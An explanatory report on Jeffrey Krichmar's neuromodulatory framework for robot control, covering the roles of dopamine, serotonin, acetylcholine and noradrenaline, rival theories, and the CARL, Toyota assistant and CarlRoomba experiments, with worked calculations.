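# Jeffrey Krichmar's neuromodulatory framework for adaptive behavior in robots

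## The 2008 proposal: four signals with one common effect

Jeffrey Krichmar's neuromodulatory framework proposes controlling robots with systems modelled on four chemical signalling systems found in all vertebrates: dopamine, serotonin, acetylcholine and noradrenaline. Krichmar published it in the journal *Adaptive Behavior* in 2008, as *The Neuromodulatory System – A Framework for Survival and Adaptive Behavior in a Challenging World*. He argued, roughly, that these chemicals make an animal act decisively when something important happens and let it explore when nothing does, and that a machine with simple copies of the four systems could do the same. Krichmar and colleagues later tested the idea on neurorobots, which are physical robots controlled by a simulated nervous system modelled on part of a real one.

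Krichmar has been a professor at the University of California, Irvine, since 2008. Earlier, at The Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, Krichmar wrote a series of papers with the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman on "brain-based devices", the forerunners of the robots in this report. The papers are listed in Krichmar's *Curriculum Vitae*.

### What a neuromodulator does

Brain cells often signal each other directly. One cell releases glutamate, which excites the next cell, or GABA, which inhibits it. A neuromodulator is a chemical that a small group of cells releases over wide areas, and it mainly changes how other cells respond and learn. *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function* (Aston-Jones and Cohen, 2005) describes neuromodulators as altering the effects of glutamate and GABA instead of exciting or inhibiting cells themselves.

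The groups of cells are small for how widely they reach. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* (Avery and Krichmar, 2017) reports that they contain thousands of cells in rodents and tens of thousands in humans. The locus coeruleus, a pigmented spot in the brainstem with about 16,000 noradrenaline cells on each side, supplies all the noradrenaline in the human cerebral cortex.

These cells are active on two timescales, and much of the 2008 proposal depends on the difference between them. Phasic activity is a short burst of release triggered by an event, such as a sudden noise. Tonic activity is the background level, which changes slowly and can stay high or low for minutes.

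### The two premises and the four roles

Krichmar and Hwu (2022), in *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, restate the two premises of the 2008 paper. The first is that all the neuromodulatory systems have the same effect on behavior, driving the organism to be decisive when conditions call for it and leaving it free to explore when no event is pressing. The second is that the systems differ mainly in which events activate them. A reward and a threat would therefore both switch the brain into decisive action, but through different chemicals and toward different actions.

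Dopamine is associated with expected reward. Dopamine cells fire in bursts when an outcome is better than predicted and pause when it is worse. This pattern closely resembles the prediction error in reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that learn from reward.

Serotonin is associated with threat and cost. Much of the human evidence comes from acute tryptophan depletion, a diet that temporarily reduces the brain's supply of the amino acid it uses to make serotonin. Avery and Krichmar cite experiments in which volunteers on this diet held back less from actions that predicted punishment. Drugs that enhance serotonin function had the opposite effect and made people more averse to causing harm.

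Acetylcholine supports attentional effort. When experimenters remove its projections to the cortex, animals lose some of their ability to concentrate harder when a task demands it. Noradrenaline is associated with novelty and surprise. Its cells respond to new or striking objects and to the odd one out in a series. Aston-Jones and Cohen note that tapping on the cage door around feeding time activates the locus coeruleus, and the animal turns to look. The response to a new stimulus fades if no reward follows.

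### How a burst settles a choice

Krichmar's 2015 lecture slides, *Cognitive Anteater Robotics Laboratory (CARL)*, reproduce the opening page of a 2012 paper that describes a shared mechanism for this effect. An important event triggers a phasic burst, which strengthens both incoming sensory signals and the inhibition between competing groups of cells. The burst does not strengthen recurrent activity, the signals that cells in the cortex pass among themselves and that carry over their recent activity. New sensory evidence therefore has more influence relative to leftover activity, and the option it favors can quickly suppress the others.

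An invented example with two neurons shows the arithmetic. Neuron A stands for "approach the object" and neuron B for "follow the wall". At each step a neuron's new activity is

new activity = s × (sensory input) + 0.5 × (own last activity) − w × (rival's last activity),

held between 0 and 1. The robot commits to an option once its neuron passes 0.7. The senses slightly favor A, with an input of 0.3 against 0.2 for B, and both neurons start at 0.4. Without a burst, s is 1 and w is 0.1. During a burst, s rises to 2 and w to 0.8, while the recurrent term keeps its weight of 0.5.

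| Step | No burst: A | No burst: B | Burst: A | Burst: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.00 |

Without the burst, the two neurons settle at about 0.54 and 0.29, both below the threshold. In a real controller, random noise would then determine the next action, and the robot would appear to be exploring. With the burst, A wins in three steps and B falls silent. Both changes matter. If the burst doubled the sensory input but left inhibition alone, A would still win, but B would settle at 0.60, close enough to the threshold for a little noise to trigger a second, conflicting action.

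The burst in this example carries no information about which option is better. If the two inputs were swapped, B would win just as fast. Such a system decides quickly and firmly, but whether it decides correctly depends on its senses and on which events the designer has wired to which signals.

How well does the mechanism match real brains? For noradrenaline, quite well. In many brain areas, as Aston-Jones and Cohen report, it enlarges a cell's response to input, whether that response is excitation or inhibition, while reducing the cell's spontaneous firing. They describe this as a rise in gain, the steepness g in the curve

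activity = 1 / (1 + e^(−g × input)).

With g at 1, inputs of +1 and −1 give activities of 0.73 and 0.27. With g at 3, they give 0.95 and 0.05, which roughly doubles the contrast between an excited and an inhibited cell. Acetylcholine also fits the proposal, since there is good evidence that it boosts sensory input to the cortex relative to recurrent input.

Dopamine is harder to fit in. According to Avery and Krichmar, phasic dopamine in the striatum acts mainly on D1 receptors and tonic dopamine on D2 receptors, while the reverse appears to be true in the prefrontal cortex. A burst of dopamine may therefore have quite different effects in the two regions. Krichmar's later work seems to allow for this. In the 2013 open-field robot, acetylcholine and noradrenaline handle gating and sharpen the competition, while dopamine and serotonin push toward particular actions.

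### Where the idea came from, and two rival maps

Aston-Jones and Cohen's theory of noradrenaline had already linked bursts to decisiveness. Recordings from monkeys doing simple decision tasks showed two modes of activity in the locus coeruleus. In the phasic mode, bursts accompanied the monkeys' decisions, and their responses were accurate. In the tonic mode, baseline activity was high, the bursts disappeared and the monkeys became distractible. Aston-Jones and Cohen propose that the phasic mode serves exploitation, getting the most out of the current task, and the tonic mode serves exploration, the search for something better. On their account, frontal brain areas that weigh rewards and costs switch the system between modes. Krichmar (2013), in *A neurorobotic platform to test the influence of neuromodulatory signaling*, acknowledges that an earlier robot model with phasic dopamine and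 serotonin had likewise assumed that bursts produce decisive action and that choice becomes more arbitrary without them.

The 2008 framework extends the noradrenaline theory from one chemical to four, and changes it in three other ways. In Aston-Jones and Cohen's account, the burst follows the brain's decision about a stimulus and helps carry it out, whereas in the 2008 framework an event causes the burst, which helps make the decision. Aston-Jones and Cohen have an animal explore when its current task stops being rewarding. Krichmar has it explore when nothing urgent is happening, which as worded would include an animal in the middle of a dull but rewarding routine. Finally, performance in the noradrenaline theory follows an inverted U as tonic levels rise, so an animal without bursts may be distractible because the level is high or drowsy because it is very low, but the 2008 premises do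 not include drowsiness.

Angela Yu and Peter Dayan's 2005 theory, which Avery and Krichmar review, distinguishes the roles of acetylcholine and noradrenaline more exactly, based on two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a cue points to the correct side 80 percent of the time. A single miss is unsurprising because the cue is known to be unreliable. In the theory, acetylcholine tracks this expected uncertainty. Ten misses in a row would happen by chance in only about one in ten million runs of ten trials, so the rule has almost certainly changed. Noradrenaline signals this unexpected uncertainty.

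The mathematics is Bayes' rule, under which the belief in a hypothesis h after seeing data d is

p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / Z,

where p(h) is the prior belief, p(d | h) is how well the hypothesis predicts the data, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. High acetylcholine shifts weight from the prior to the senses. A burst of noradrenaline marks the prior itself as out of date. Yu and Dayan also wanted a calculation that a brain could plausibly carry out. Keeping track of every possible context would be too expensive and keeping track of none would perform badly, so their model holds on to one best guess together with a measure of doubt about it.

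This supports Krichmar's link between noradrenaline and surprise. It fits less well with the idea that acetylcholine also works through bursts, since a running estimate of a cue's reliability changes slowly. In 2012, Avery, Krichmar and two colleagues built a neural network based on Yu and Dayan's theory. In the model, noradrenaline rose sharply in response to a surprising stimulus, while acetylcholine rose more gradually.

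Kenji Doya's theory of 2002 covers the same four chemicals as Krichmar's and is its nearest rival. Doya matched each one to a term in temporal difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the learner keeps an estimate V of the future reward to expect from each situation. After each step it computes an error,

δ = r + γ × V(new situation) − V(old situation),

where r is the reward just received, and then corrects the old estimate by α × δ. The discount factor γ sets how much future reward counts. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its value, and at 0.5 it keeps a thousandth. The learning rate α sets how far one error moves the estimate. Choosing an action takes one more setting, the balance between the best-known option and untried ones.

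| Chemical | Main source cells | Role for Krichmar | Role for Doya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Ventral tegmental area, substantia nigra | Expected reward | Prediction error (δ) |
| Serotonin | Raphe nuclei | Threat or cost | Discounting of future reward (γ) |
| Acetylcholine | Basal forebrain | Attentional effort | Learning rate (α) |
| Noradrenaline | Locus coeruleus | Novelty or surprise | Exploration against exploitation |

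Only the dopamine row shows substantial agreement. Doya's signals mostly set the parameters of a learning process, while Krichmar's alert the animal and change what it does now. With less serotonin, an animal should become impatient on Doya's account and careless of danger on Krichmar's. Experiments have found both effects in people with depleted tryptophan, who lean toward small immediate rewards over larger delayed ones and are less inhibited by the prospect of punishment. Later modelers have also revised Doya's assignments, giving the learning rate to serotonin or to noradrenaline. *Modulators of decision making* (Doya, 2008), a review from the same year as Krichmar's proposal, ties dopamine to accepting a large cost for a high expected reward, and noradrenaline to exploration when outcomes are uncertain.

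### Serotonin as dopamine's opponent

Opponency is the idea that dopamine and serotonin push behavior in opposite directions, a natural assumption if dopamine goes with reward and serotonin with threat. The 2013 robot depends on this idea. *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (Daw, Kakade and Dayan, 2002) gives the best-known mathematical version. It proposes that tonic serotonin might track the average rate of reward and tonic dopamine the average rate of punishment, the reverse of what most readers would guess.

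Daw and colleagues start from the fact that a cell cannot fire at a negative rate. Dopamine cells fire slowly at rest, so they have little room to signal that things are worse than predicted. A second system could carry the negative part:

δ = (dopamine signal) − (serotonin signal).

They then consider an animal whose life does not divide into separate trials. Such an animal should judge each reward against its long-run average, r̄, and the error becomes

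δ = r − r̄ + V(new situation) − V(old situation).

The average reward, r̄, enters with a minus sign, so the model assigns it to serotonin. If one unit of reward arrives every ten steps, r̄ and tonic serotonin are both 0.1, and every step without reward counts as slightly worse than expected. Tonic serotonin thus tracks the average rate of reward and, by the same argument with the signs reversed, tonic dopamine tracks the average rate of punishment. Daw and colleagues also speculate that bursts of serotonin might signal errors in predicting punishment.

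Krichmar's 2013 paper describes Daw and colleagues' theory correctly, as do Avery and Krichmar. Krichmar and Hwu reverse the two tonic signals, with serotonin following punishment and dopamine following reward. The slip is understandable because the reversed version is closer to how Krichmar's own robot works, where tonic serotonin rises after a frightening event. The robot therefore does not implement the theory and cannot count as evidence for it. Krichmar remarks in 2013 that empirical support for the theory's tonic and phasic roles has been hard to find.

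The broader claim that serotonin and dopamine oppose each other in some way has more support. Daw and colleagues review drug studies in which boosting serotonin weakened behaviors that dopamine promotes, such as feeding, working for a reward and pressing a lever for electrical stimulation of the brain. Blocking serotonin had the opposite effect, though many of the drugs also affect other systems. There is also some direct physiological evidence, since serotonin reduces the excitatory input to dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area and inhibits dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. There is much less evidence that dopamine inhibits serotonin. Krichmar wired the 2013 robot accordingly, with serotonin inhibiting dopamine and no connection from dopamine to serotonin.

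Opposite *behavior* may not require even the one-way connection. Krichmar's group had earlier simulated a player in the Hawk-Dove game, in which two players either fight over a resource or share it. One part of the network tracked the expected gain from fighting and another the expected cost. The player tended to fight when the gain signal was stronger and to share otherwise, though the two systems did not directly oppose each other. So an animal's swings between boldness and caution don't alone show that one chemical is suppressing the other. The animal may just be facing both possible gains and dangers.

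### Does each chemical have its own event?

The premise that different events activate different systems is the more open to challenge of the two. Dopamine cells respond to any striking or new stimulus, whatever its reward value. Avery and Krichmar base this claim on a 2010 review by Ethan Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, whose title names three functions for dopamine, "rewarding, aversive, and alerting". Some of these responses also occur before the frontal cortex could have worked out what the stimulus predicts. In an alternative theory, these bursts of dopamine activity mark events worth investigating, so that the animal can discover new actions. That function would be useful in a curious robot, but it makes dopamine much harder to distinguish from noradrenaline.

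Serotonin is harder to fit into the framework. Rats wait longer for a reward when their serotonin cells are more active, which has no obvious connection with threat. Stimulating the raphe nuclei can be rewarding enough that animals will work for it. Recordings from genetically identified serotonin cells have not settled what they encode, possibly because the cells are not all of one kind. Daw and colleagues had already identified a problem for both premises. In the recordings available in 2002, serotonin cells did not obviously change their firing in response to the significant events expected to drive them. If serotonin cells do not reliably fire in bursts in response to threats, they do not provide the trigger that the framework needs.

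Acetylcholine also has more than one role, depending on where it acts in the brain. Its projections to the prefrontal and parietal cortex increase attention to what matters, while its projections to the hippocampus and cingulate cortex help the animal stop attending to what does not. Rats with damage to the hippocampal pathway could not withdraw their attention from a stimulus normally. Both roles involve managing attention, but they can't be described as a single broadcast signal to "try harder".

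Avery and Krichmar concede most of this. They compare the 2008 scheme with Doya's and write that "in neither case are things this simple". They reply that all four systems contribute to some degree to attention and novelty detection, and that each signals events that matter to the organism, whatever else it does. They add that the systems are interconnected. Zaldivar and Krichmar surveyed gene activity in the mouse brain and found high levels of receptors for all four chemicals in the ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine, and in the part of the basal forebrain that supplies acetylcholine. Under some conditions, dopamine cells also take up serotonin into their terminals.

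This supports the common effect but weakens the case for separate triggers. The more the four systems share a response to novelty, the more plausible it is that they all help an animal drop what it is doing and act, but the harder it is to predict which chemical will surge from whether an event is a threat or a reward. A fair test would record all four systems in the same animal as it encountered equally unfamiliar rewards, threats, hard discriminations and plain surprises. If the responses still differed by type of event, the 2008 division would hold as a matter of degree. The question is less pressing for robots, because the builder decides what triggers each signal.

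## Two robots that learn what to attend to

Krichmar first tested the framework on a robot called CARL, named after the Cognitive Anteater Robotics Laboratory at Irvine. He built it with Brian Cox, an engineer who had worked on animatronics in Hollywood. In *Neuromodulation as a robot controller* (2009), Cox and Krichmar wrote that they wanted a robot that would focus on the right object, ignore distractions and respond quickly to important events.

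### CARL and the colored panels

CARL had cameras, microphones and feelers. Its simulated nervous system had more than 50,000 neurons and nearly two million connections, according to *I, CARL* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2008). The robot drove around on a floor of 25 panels that lit up in changing colors. The panels could flash six colors, but the experiment seems to have used four. *CARL and the Brain*, an article in the campus newspaper New University, lists them as red, green, blue and magenta.

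Green panels also transmitted a signal to a receiver on CARL's underside, and the controller treated this signal as good. Red panels transmitted a bad signal, which was a software cue, although the university's publicity called it a shock. The other colors were neutral.

*Design Principles for Neurorobotics* shows activity in the simulated brain during one approach and one withdrawal. During the approach, the visual area for green, the ventral tegmental area (which supplies dopamine), and the motor neurons for "find" were strongly active. During the withdrawal, the activity was in the visual area for red, the raphe nuclei (which supply serotonin), and the motor neurons for "flee".

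The burst of dopamine or serotonin sharpened the competition between the two responses and also controlled learning. Krichmar (2010), in *Neurorobotics*, describes the general principle that a positive value signal produced by a behavior changes the connections that were active at the time, so that the same situation is more likely to produce that behavior again. A negative signal makes the behavior less likely.

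A simplified rule, not CARL's own equation, shows how this works. Let w be the strength of the connection from a color to the action that the robot has just taken, and let

new w = w + 0.5 × burst × (1 − w),

where the burst is 1 if a value signal arrives and 0 otherwise. If green starts at 0.2, three rewarded encounters take it to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Blue also starts at 0.2 and stays there however often it flashes, because no burst ever opens its connection to change.

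As CARL gained experience, it developed a strong bias toward the two meaningful colors and came to ignore the neutral ones, both in how it drove and in its simulated neural activity. Cox and Krichmar had not planned this. The rule above suggests that blue stayed weak while the meaningful colors grew stronger, and competition between them then shut blue out, without CARL having to learn that blue was unimportant.

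This is a useful result, but CARL covered only part of the framework. New University reports that the robot's brain then included systems for reward and punishment, but not yet those for attention and uncertainty. CARL was also designed around the two premises of 2008, so it shows that a robot built on them can learn to concentrate, but not that brains work this way.

### A step between: rewards that move

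A robot that has learned to ignore something may be slow to notice when it starts to matter. Psychologists study this with reversal learning, in which an animal learns where a reward is and the experimenter then moves it. Oros and Krichmar gave the task to a robot in 2012, in *Neuromodulation, Attention and Localization Using a Novel Android Robotic Platform*. They mounted an Android phone on the chassis of a remote-control car and let it drive around a field with two GPS locations 15 meters apart. Only one location held a reward at a time, and after about three visits the reward ran out there and appeared at the other.

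The network had two acetylcholine pathways, one that raised attention to the rewarding location and another that suppressed attention to the useless location. Dopamine strengthened learning in the first pathway and erased it in the second. The dopamine level was 5 × (reward − energy), or zero if that was negative, with the reward set at 1 when present. A robot with its energy at 0.4 released 3.0 units of dopamine on finding the reward, compared with 0.5 for a robot at 0.9. The robot managed the reversal in 8.5 minutes on average in an experiment of ten trials.

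### The Toyota robot and the changing goal

Xinyun Zou, Soheil Kolouri, Praveen Pilly and Krichmar then gave a robot the harder problem of working out what currently mattered to somebody else. They published the study in 2020, and it forms a chapter of Zou's 2021 dissertation, *Neurorobotic Investigation of Biologically Plausible Neural Networks*. The robot, a Toyota Human Support Robot, worked in a classroom with a user who had one of four actions in mind: eat, work on a computer, read or say hi. It had to guess the action, find a suitable object, and either fetch it or point to it. The user then answered yes or no. The user's goal changed every 50 trials without warning, and objects could move or disappear between trials.

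Each action came with a list of objects, such as apples, pizza and forks for "eat". The robot photographed the room from three angles and passed the pictures to a network that could already recognize 80 kinds of object. It then ran this network backward from the objects on the list to find which pixels supported them, and subtracted the pixels that supported other things equally well. It kept the region with the strongest result, blacked out everything else and ran the network forward again to name the object. The team liked this method, called contrastive excitation backprop, because it resembles acetylcholine's two effects on attention.

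The choice of goal depended on five numbers: an acetylcholine level A for each of the four goals, starting at 1, and one noradrenaline level, starting at 0.25. The probability of guessing goal i was

p(i) = e^(10 × A_i) / (the sum of e^(10 × A_j) over all four goals).

After a success, the robot multiplied the acetylcholine level of the guessed goal by 1.35, up to a ceiling of 10, and multiplied the noradrenaline level by 0.75, down to a floor of 0.25. After a failure, it multiplied the same acetylcholine level by 0.95 and the noradrenaline level by 1.15. If noradrenaline rose above m / (0.5 + m), where m is the average of the four acetylcholine levels, the robot reset all five levels to their starting values.

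Suppose that the user has wanted to eat for some time, so that "eat" has reached 10 and the other three goals stand at 1. The user now wants to read. With the robot's settings, the rules give these values:

| Failures since the change | Acetylcholine for "eat" | Noradrenaline | Reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 8.57 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 7.35 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 6.63 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
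| 9 | 6.30 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The ninth failure triggers the reset, and each goal again has a 25 percent chance. The robot tries goals more or less at random until "read" succeeds. That success raises "read" to 1.35, which gives it a probability above 90 percent on the next trial. Without the reset, "eat" would need about 45 failures to fall back to 1, by which time the goal would be about to change again. A single failure during a run of successes does no harm, because the next success returns noradrenaline to its minimum.

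In five runs, the robot took an average of 13 trials to adapt to a new goal. It guessed the wrong goal 23.8 percent of the time and misidentified the object 30.6 percent of the time. Thirteen of every 50 trials is 26 percent, so slow adaptation could account for nearly all the wrong goals. If the object errors are a share of all trials, as they are in the team's other experiment, the robot got both the goal and the object right only about 46 percent of the time. That would make it a frustrating assistant, although it is well above the rate for blind guessing among four goals.

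The model departs from its sources in how it uses acetylcholine. Zou describes the acetylcholine neurons as tracking Yu and Dayan's expected uncertainty, but acetylcholine in the robot rises with every success, so it works more like confidence.

The second departure is from the 2008 framework itself. Zou repeats Krichmar's premise that phasic activity makes an agent decisive and tonic activity makes it explore. Yet in this model, a phasic burst of noradrenaline erases the robot's preferences and makes it explore. Calling the burst decisive because it ends a failing strategy stretches the premise a good deal. The robot tests something closer to Yu and Dayan's idea of a reset after surprise than to a general switch into decisive action.

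### How much the neuromodulators contributed

The team ran its comparison models on a simpler task without the robot. The network received pairs of noisy handwritten digits and had to pick the even, odd, low or high one, depending on a hidden goal that changed about every 400 trials. Between changes, the main goal applied on 99, 85 or 70 percent of trials, and its opposite (odd instead of even, for example) applied on the rest.

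| Version | Main goal and digit right | Wrong goal | Trials to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 75.1% | 18.0% | 30 |
| No noradrenaline | 70.8% | 21.6% | 54 |
| No acetylcholine | 19.8% | 70.9% | 400 |
| Highest acetylcholine always wins | 76.4% | 16.5% | 24 |
| Keep a goal until it fails, then guess at random | 63.1% | 29.0% | 23 |

Removing acetylcholine ruined the model, unsurprisingly, because those four numbers were its only memory of which goals had worked. Removing noradrenaline lowered accuracy by about four percentage points but nearly doubled the time to adapt, which is fair evidence that the reset works as its designers intended.

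The crude rule in the bottom row, which has no neuromodulators, adapted slightly faster than the full model but made many more errors because every unreliable trial misled it. The version in the row above, which always picks the strongest goal, beat the full model on all three measures. Zou prefers the full model's probabilistic choice because it gives the less common goal more chance of being chosen. Plots of single runs appear to show this, but on average the full model got that goal right on 0.7 percent of trials and the strongest-goal version on 0.8 percent.

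The results also depend on the settings. *Neuromodulated Goal-Driven Perception in Uncertain Domains* (Zou, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier version of the digit experiment, which multiplied acetylcholine by 1.04 after a success. The later version used 1.40. The earlier model got the main goal and digit right on 49.5 percent of trials with changing reliability, compared with 75.1 percent for the later one. Both papers state that a wide range of settings gives stable results. That may be true, but accuracy seems to need tuning.

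The team did not compare the crude rule with the neuromodulatory model on the robot, so we don't know which would have done better. The user's goal was fully reliable between changes, so a wrong guess was a good reason to switch at once, and random guessing among four goals finds the right one after four tries on average. But the robot could not tell from the user's "no" whether it had the wrong goal or had mistaken the object. With so many object errors, the crude rule would often have dropped the right goal. The slower neuromodulatory model could tolerate such mistakes, which may be the best practical argument for it.

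### Learned and built in

CARL learned which colors predicted good and bad signals. Its designers decided which signals were good or bad and supplied the two responses, find and flee. *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* argues that a robot should have such an innate value system, which triggers suitable reflexes and from which the robot can learn what predicts value. The colors were arbitrary, so if the two signals had been swapped, the same learning rule should have produced a robot that chased red and fled green.

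The Toyota robot's designers gave it more to start with: the four goals, the list of objects for each, a trained recognition network and the rule that "yes" means success. Only the five numbers changed while it worked. It could discover that the user now wanted to read, but it could not discover a goal outside those four. Zou leaves new goals to future work. A laptop is on the lists for both reading and working, so a robot that brought one on a wrong guess of "read" might please a user who wanted to work, and strengthen the wrong goal.

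### Against conventional controllers

In the 2010 chapter, Krichmar argues that conventional controllers lack what neuromodulation offers. He writes that behavior-based robots, which run on layers of fixed reactions, do not learn from experience, that probabilistic controllers need accurate models of the robot's sensors and motors, and that robots trained by reinforcement learning pursue reward without addressing attention, novelty or threat. These are reasonable criticisms of typical systems of the time, but they are weaker as claims about what such systems could do, because an engineer can give a reinforcement learner a penalty for red panels and a bonus for new ones.

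Neither study settles the matter. The closest thing to a comparison for CARL is a remark in New University that Cox and Krichmar's own earlier models could not focus as well in noisy surroundings. CARL's task was also easy by engineering standards, with a handful of colors and two outcomes, and a standard reinforcement learner would probably have mastered it. A more interesting comparison would test whether that learner also came to ignore the neutral colors, and how quickly each recovered if blue suddenly became dangerous.

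For the Toyota robot, the comparison models are variants of the team's own design plus one deliberately simple rule. A Bayesian filter would have been a stronger comparison. It keeps a probability for each goal and updates it after every answer, using the known chance that the goal changes and the known rate of object errors. With four goals, this takes very little computation. If the filter adapted in fewer than 13 trials, the neuromodulatory version would have to be justified by what it suggests about brains, or by its use on problems too large for the exact calculation.

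## The robot that was curious or anxious

CarlRoomba, the robot in Krichmar's 2013 paper, chose among four ready-made behaviors in response to events. Whether it favored bold or cautious behaviors depended on slowly changing levels representing dopamine and serotonin. Unlike CARL and the Toyota robot, which learned what to pay attention to, CarlRoomba learned nothing lasting.

The controller was based on an action-selection algorithm that Krichmar had published the year before. He designed it as a minimal, general-purpose robot controller, not a detailed model of the brain. The earlier algorithm used only phasic bursts. The 2013 version added tonic levels, an inhibitory connection from serotonin to dopamine, and a small simulated frontal cortex that could quiet both systems.

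### Events, behaviors and wiring

CarlRoomba was an iRobot Create, a research version of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, with a laser range finder and a netbook on top. About once a second, the netbook read the sensors, updated the network and sent a command to the motors.

Three types of events could reach the network. An object event occurred when the laser detected a narrow object less than a meter away. A light event occurred when the average brightness of the camera image rose above 50 percent. A bump event occurred when the robot hit something or came within 20 centimeters of it.

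The four behaviors were fixed routines. Wall Follow kept the robot beside the wall on its right. Find Home moved it randomly until it detected the infrared beam of its docking station. Open Field drove it toward the emptiest part of the arena, and Explore Object drove it toward an object its laser had detected. Krichmar classed Wall Follow and Find Home as anxious and the other two as curious, using these words only to describe the robot's behavior.

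Object events excited a single dopamine neuron, because an object might be worth the risk of investigating. Light excited a single serotonin neuron, because rodents prefer the dark. A bump could mean something interesting or something harmful, so it excited both neurons. The dopamine neuron drove the neurons for Open Field and Explore Object, which Krichmar assigned to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in weighing rewards. The serotonin neuron drove the neurons for Wall Follow and Find Home, which he assigned to the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in weighing drawbacks. The robot switched to the behavior with the most active neuron only if that neuron's activity exceeded 0.67.

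Because serotonin inhibited dopamine, a bump soon after a light tended to send the robot to the wall, while the same bump in a quiet period could start an exploration. The frontal neurons also inhibited the system that drove them. When active, Wall Follow and Find Home damped the serotonin neuron, which Krichmar interprets as a signal that the brain has dealt with the threat. Open Field and Explore Object damped dopamine in the same way.

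### The attention filter

In CarlRoomba, acetylcholine and noradrenaline both served to distinguish new events from familiar ones. Each type of event had its own filter neuron. Each second the event lasted, the connection to this neuron fell to a quarter of its current strength. When the event was absent, the connection regained one twenty-fifth of its missing strength each second.

An event could raise a tonic level only while its filter neuron's activity was above 0.5. With the published settings, a steady light should get through the filter for three seconds, as the neuron's activity falls from 0.99 to 0.92 to 0.56, and then be blocked when it drops to 0.11. After a long exposure, the light would have to stay off for about 17 seconds before it could get through again.

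The filter also controlled how strongly the behaviors competed. The behavior neurons excited and inhibited one another with equal weights of +1 and −1, so these influences cancelled while the filter was inactive. As in the two-neuron example above, an active filter neuron strengthened the inhibition and the input from dopamine and serotonin, but not the excitation. Real competition therefore began only when something new happened.

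Krichmar recounts that when he impaired the filter in a 2012 test, the robot responded to every event and switched behavior constantly. In the 2013 experiments, the intact filter soon began filtering out the frequent bumps.

### A level that outlasts the event

Each time the filter passed an event, the event multiplied the matching tonic level by 1.25. In every other cycle the level moved back toward 1:

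new level = level + (1 − level) / τ,

where τ is a time constant, measured in cycles of about a second. Krichmar compares τ to the speed of re-uptake, the process by which cells take a released chemical back in. A larger τ means slower re-uptake and a longer effect. Serotonin started each trial at 2.0 and dopamine at 1.0, so the robot began on the cautious side.

The values in the table below are calculated from this rule, not recorded from the robot. The calculation assumes that a light comes on at 120 seconds, that the filter passes it for three cycles, and that nothing else happens.

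| Moment | Serotonin level, τ = 50 | Serotonin level, τ = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of trial | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Just before the light | 1.09 | 1.45 |
| After three cycles of light | 2.13 | 2.83 |
| 90 seconds later | 1.18 | 2.00 |

The level has nearly returned to rest when τ is 50, but has only fallen back to its value at the start of the trial when τ is 150.

"Tonic" has a different meaning here than in the 2008 premises, where tonic activity went with undirected exploration. In CarlRoomba, a tonic level works more like a mood. It makes one set of behaviors more likely for a minute or more, and a high level of serotonin makes exploration less likely.

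Frontal feedback could end such a mood early. Each neuron followed the S-shaped curve from the noradrenaline theory, with the gain g set at 2 for serotonin and dopamine. With tonic serotonin at 1.2, tonic dopamine at 1, no event present and the frontal neurons silent, the serotonin neuron's activity is 0.60, and it inhibits the dopamine neuron to 0.23. If the Wall Follow neuron rises to 0.9, serotonin activity falls to 0.20 and dopamine activity recovers to 0.40, so following the wall helps to end the state that caused it.

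### Seven conditions in the open field

The open-field test is a standard way of measuring anxiety in rodents. An animal in an unfamiliar space usually keeps to its nest and the walls before it enters the center, and experimenters time how long it takes to venture out. Krichmar built a version for the robot in a 3.7 square meter arena with plywood walls. The docking station was in one corner, and a cardboard column with a picture on it stood in the center. Each trial lasted 240 seconds and was dark except for ten seconds of light about halfway through. Krichmar ran each of the seven conditions five times.

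| Condition | What changed | Behavior after the light |
|---|---|---|
| Control | τ = 50 for both chemicals | Anxious for roughly 80 seconds, then curious again |
| High serotonin | Serotonin τ = 150 | Anxious to the end of the trial |
| Low serotonin | Serotonin τ = 1 | Briefly anxious, then more curious than control |
| High dopamine | Dopamine τ = 150 | Still responsive to the light, but more curious than control |
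| Low dopamine | Dopamine τ = 1 | More anxious than control |
| Medial prefrontal link to serotonin cut | No feedback to serotonin | Anxious to the end in every run |
| Orbitofrontal link to dopamine cut | No feedback to dopamine | More curious, with no response to the light in about half the runs |

In one typical control run, the robot kept mostly to the walls and the dock for the first minute and then began to explore. The light sent it back to the walls. About 90 seconds later, when tonic serotonin had decayed, two object events in quick succession drew it into the center. In all five control runs, it stayed near the dock and walls for the first 50 seconds after the light, and by 100 seconds it was spending more than half its time crossing the center or investigating the column. Krichmar puts less weight on the first half of the trials because the robot always started out facing the column.

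Krichmar writes that the high-serotonin robot "never recovers" from the light, but the trial ended only about two minutes after the light came on. In the worked example, serotonin with τ at 150 would take about five and a half minutes to fall to 1.2, compared with under a minute and a half at the control setting. A longer trial might have shown a slow recovery.

"High" and "low" refer to how slowly or quickly dopamine and serotonin returned to their resting level of 1, because Krichmar changed only the time constants. With τ at 1, the return took a single cycle. The low-serotonin robot still produced a burst of serotonin in response to the light, so it retreated briefly, but the effect did not last. Its serotonin never fell below the resting level.

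Changing dopamine levels had less dramatic effects. In a run with high dopamine, the light raised serotonin and suppressed dopamine as usual, but starting about 60 seconds later, the next few events to pass the filter triggered strong dopamine activity and more exploration. With low dopamine, an object could still occasionally attract the robot, though a bump late in one run sent it looking for the dock.

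### How the rodents compare

The control robot behaved much like the mice in a 2009 study by Fonio and colleagues, which Krichmar used as a model. Every mouse stayed near its nest at first, then made circuits along the walls and finally crossed the center. Being in a strange place presumably stressed the mice. Krichmar thought this would be hard to reproduce in a robot, so he used the light instead.

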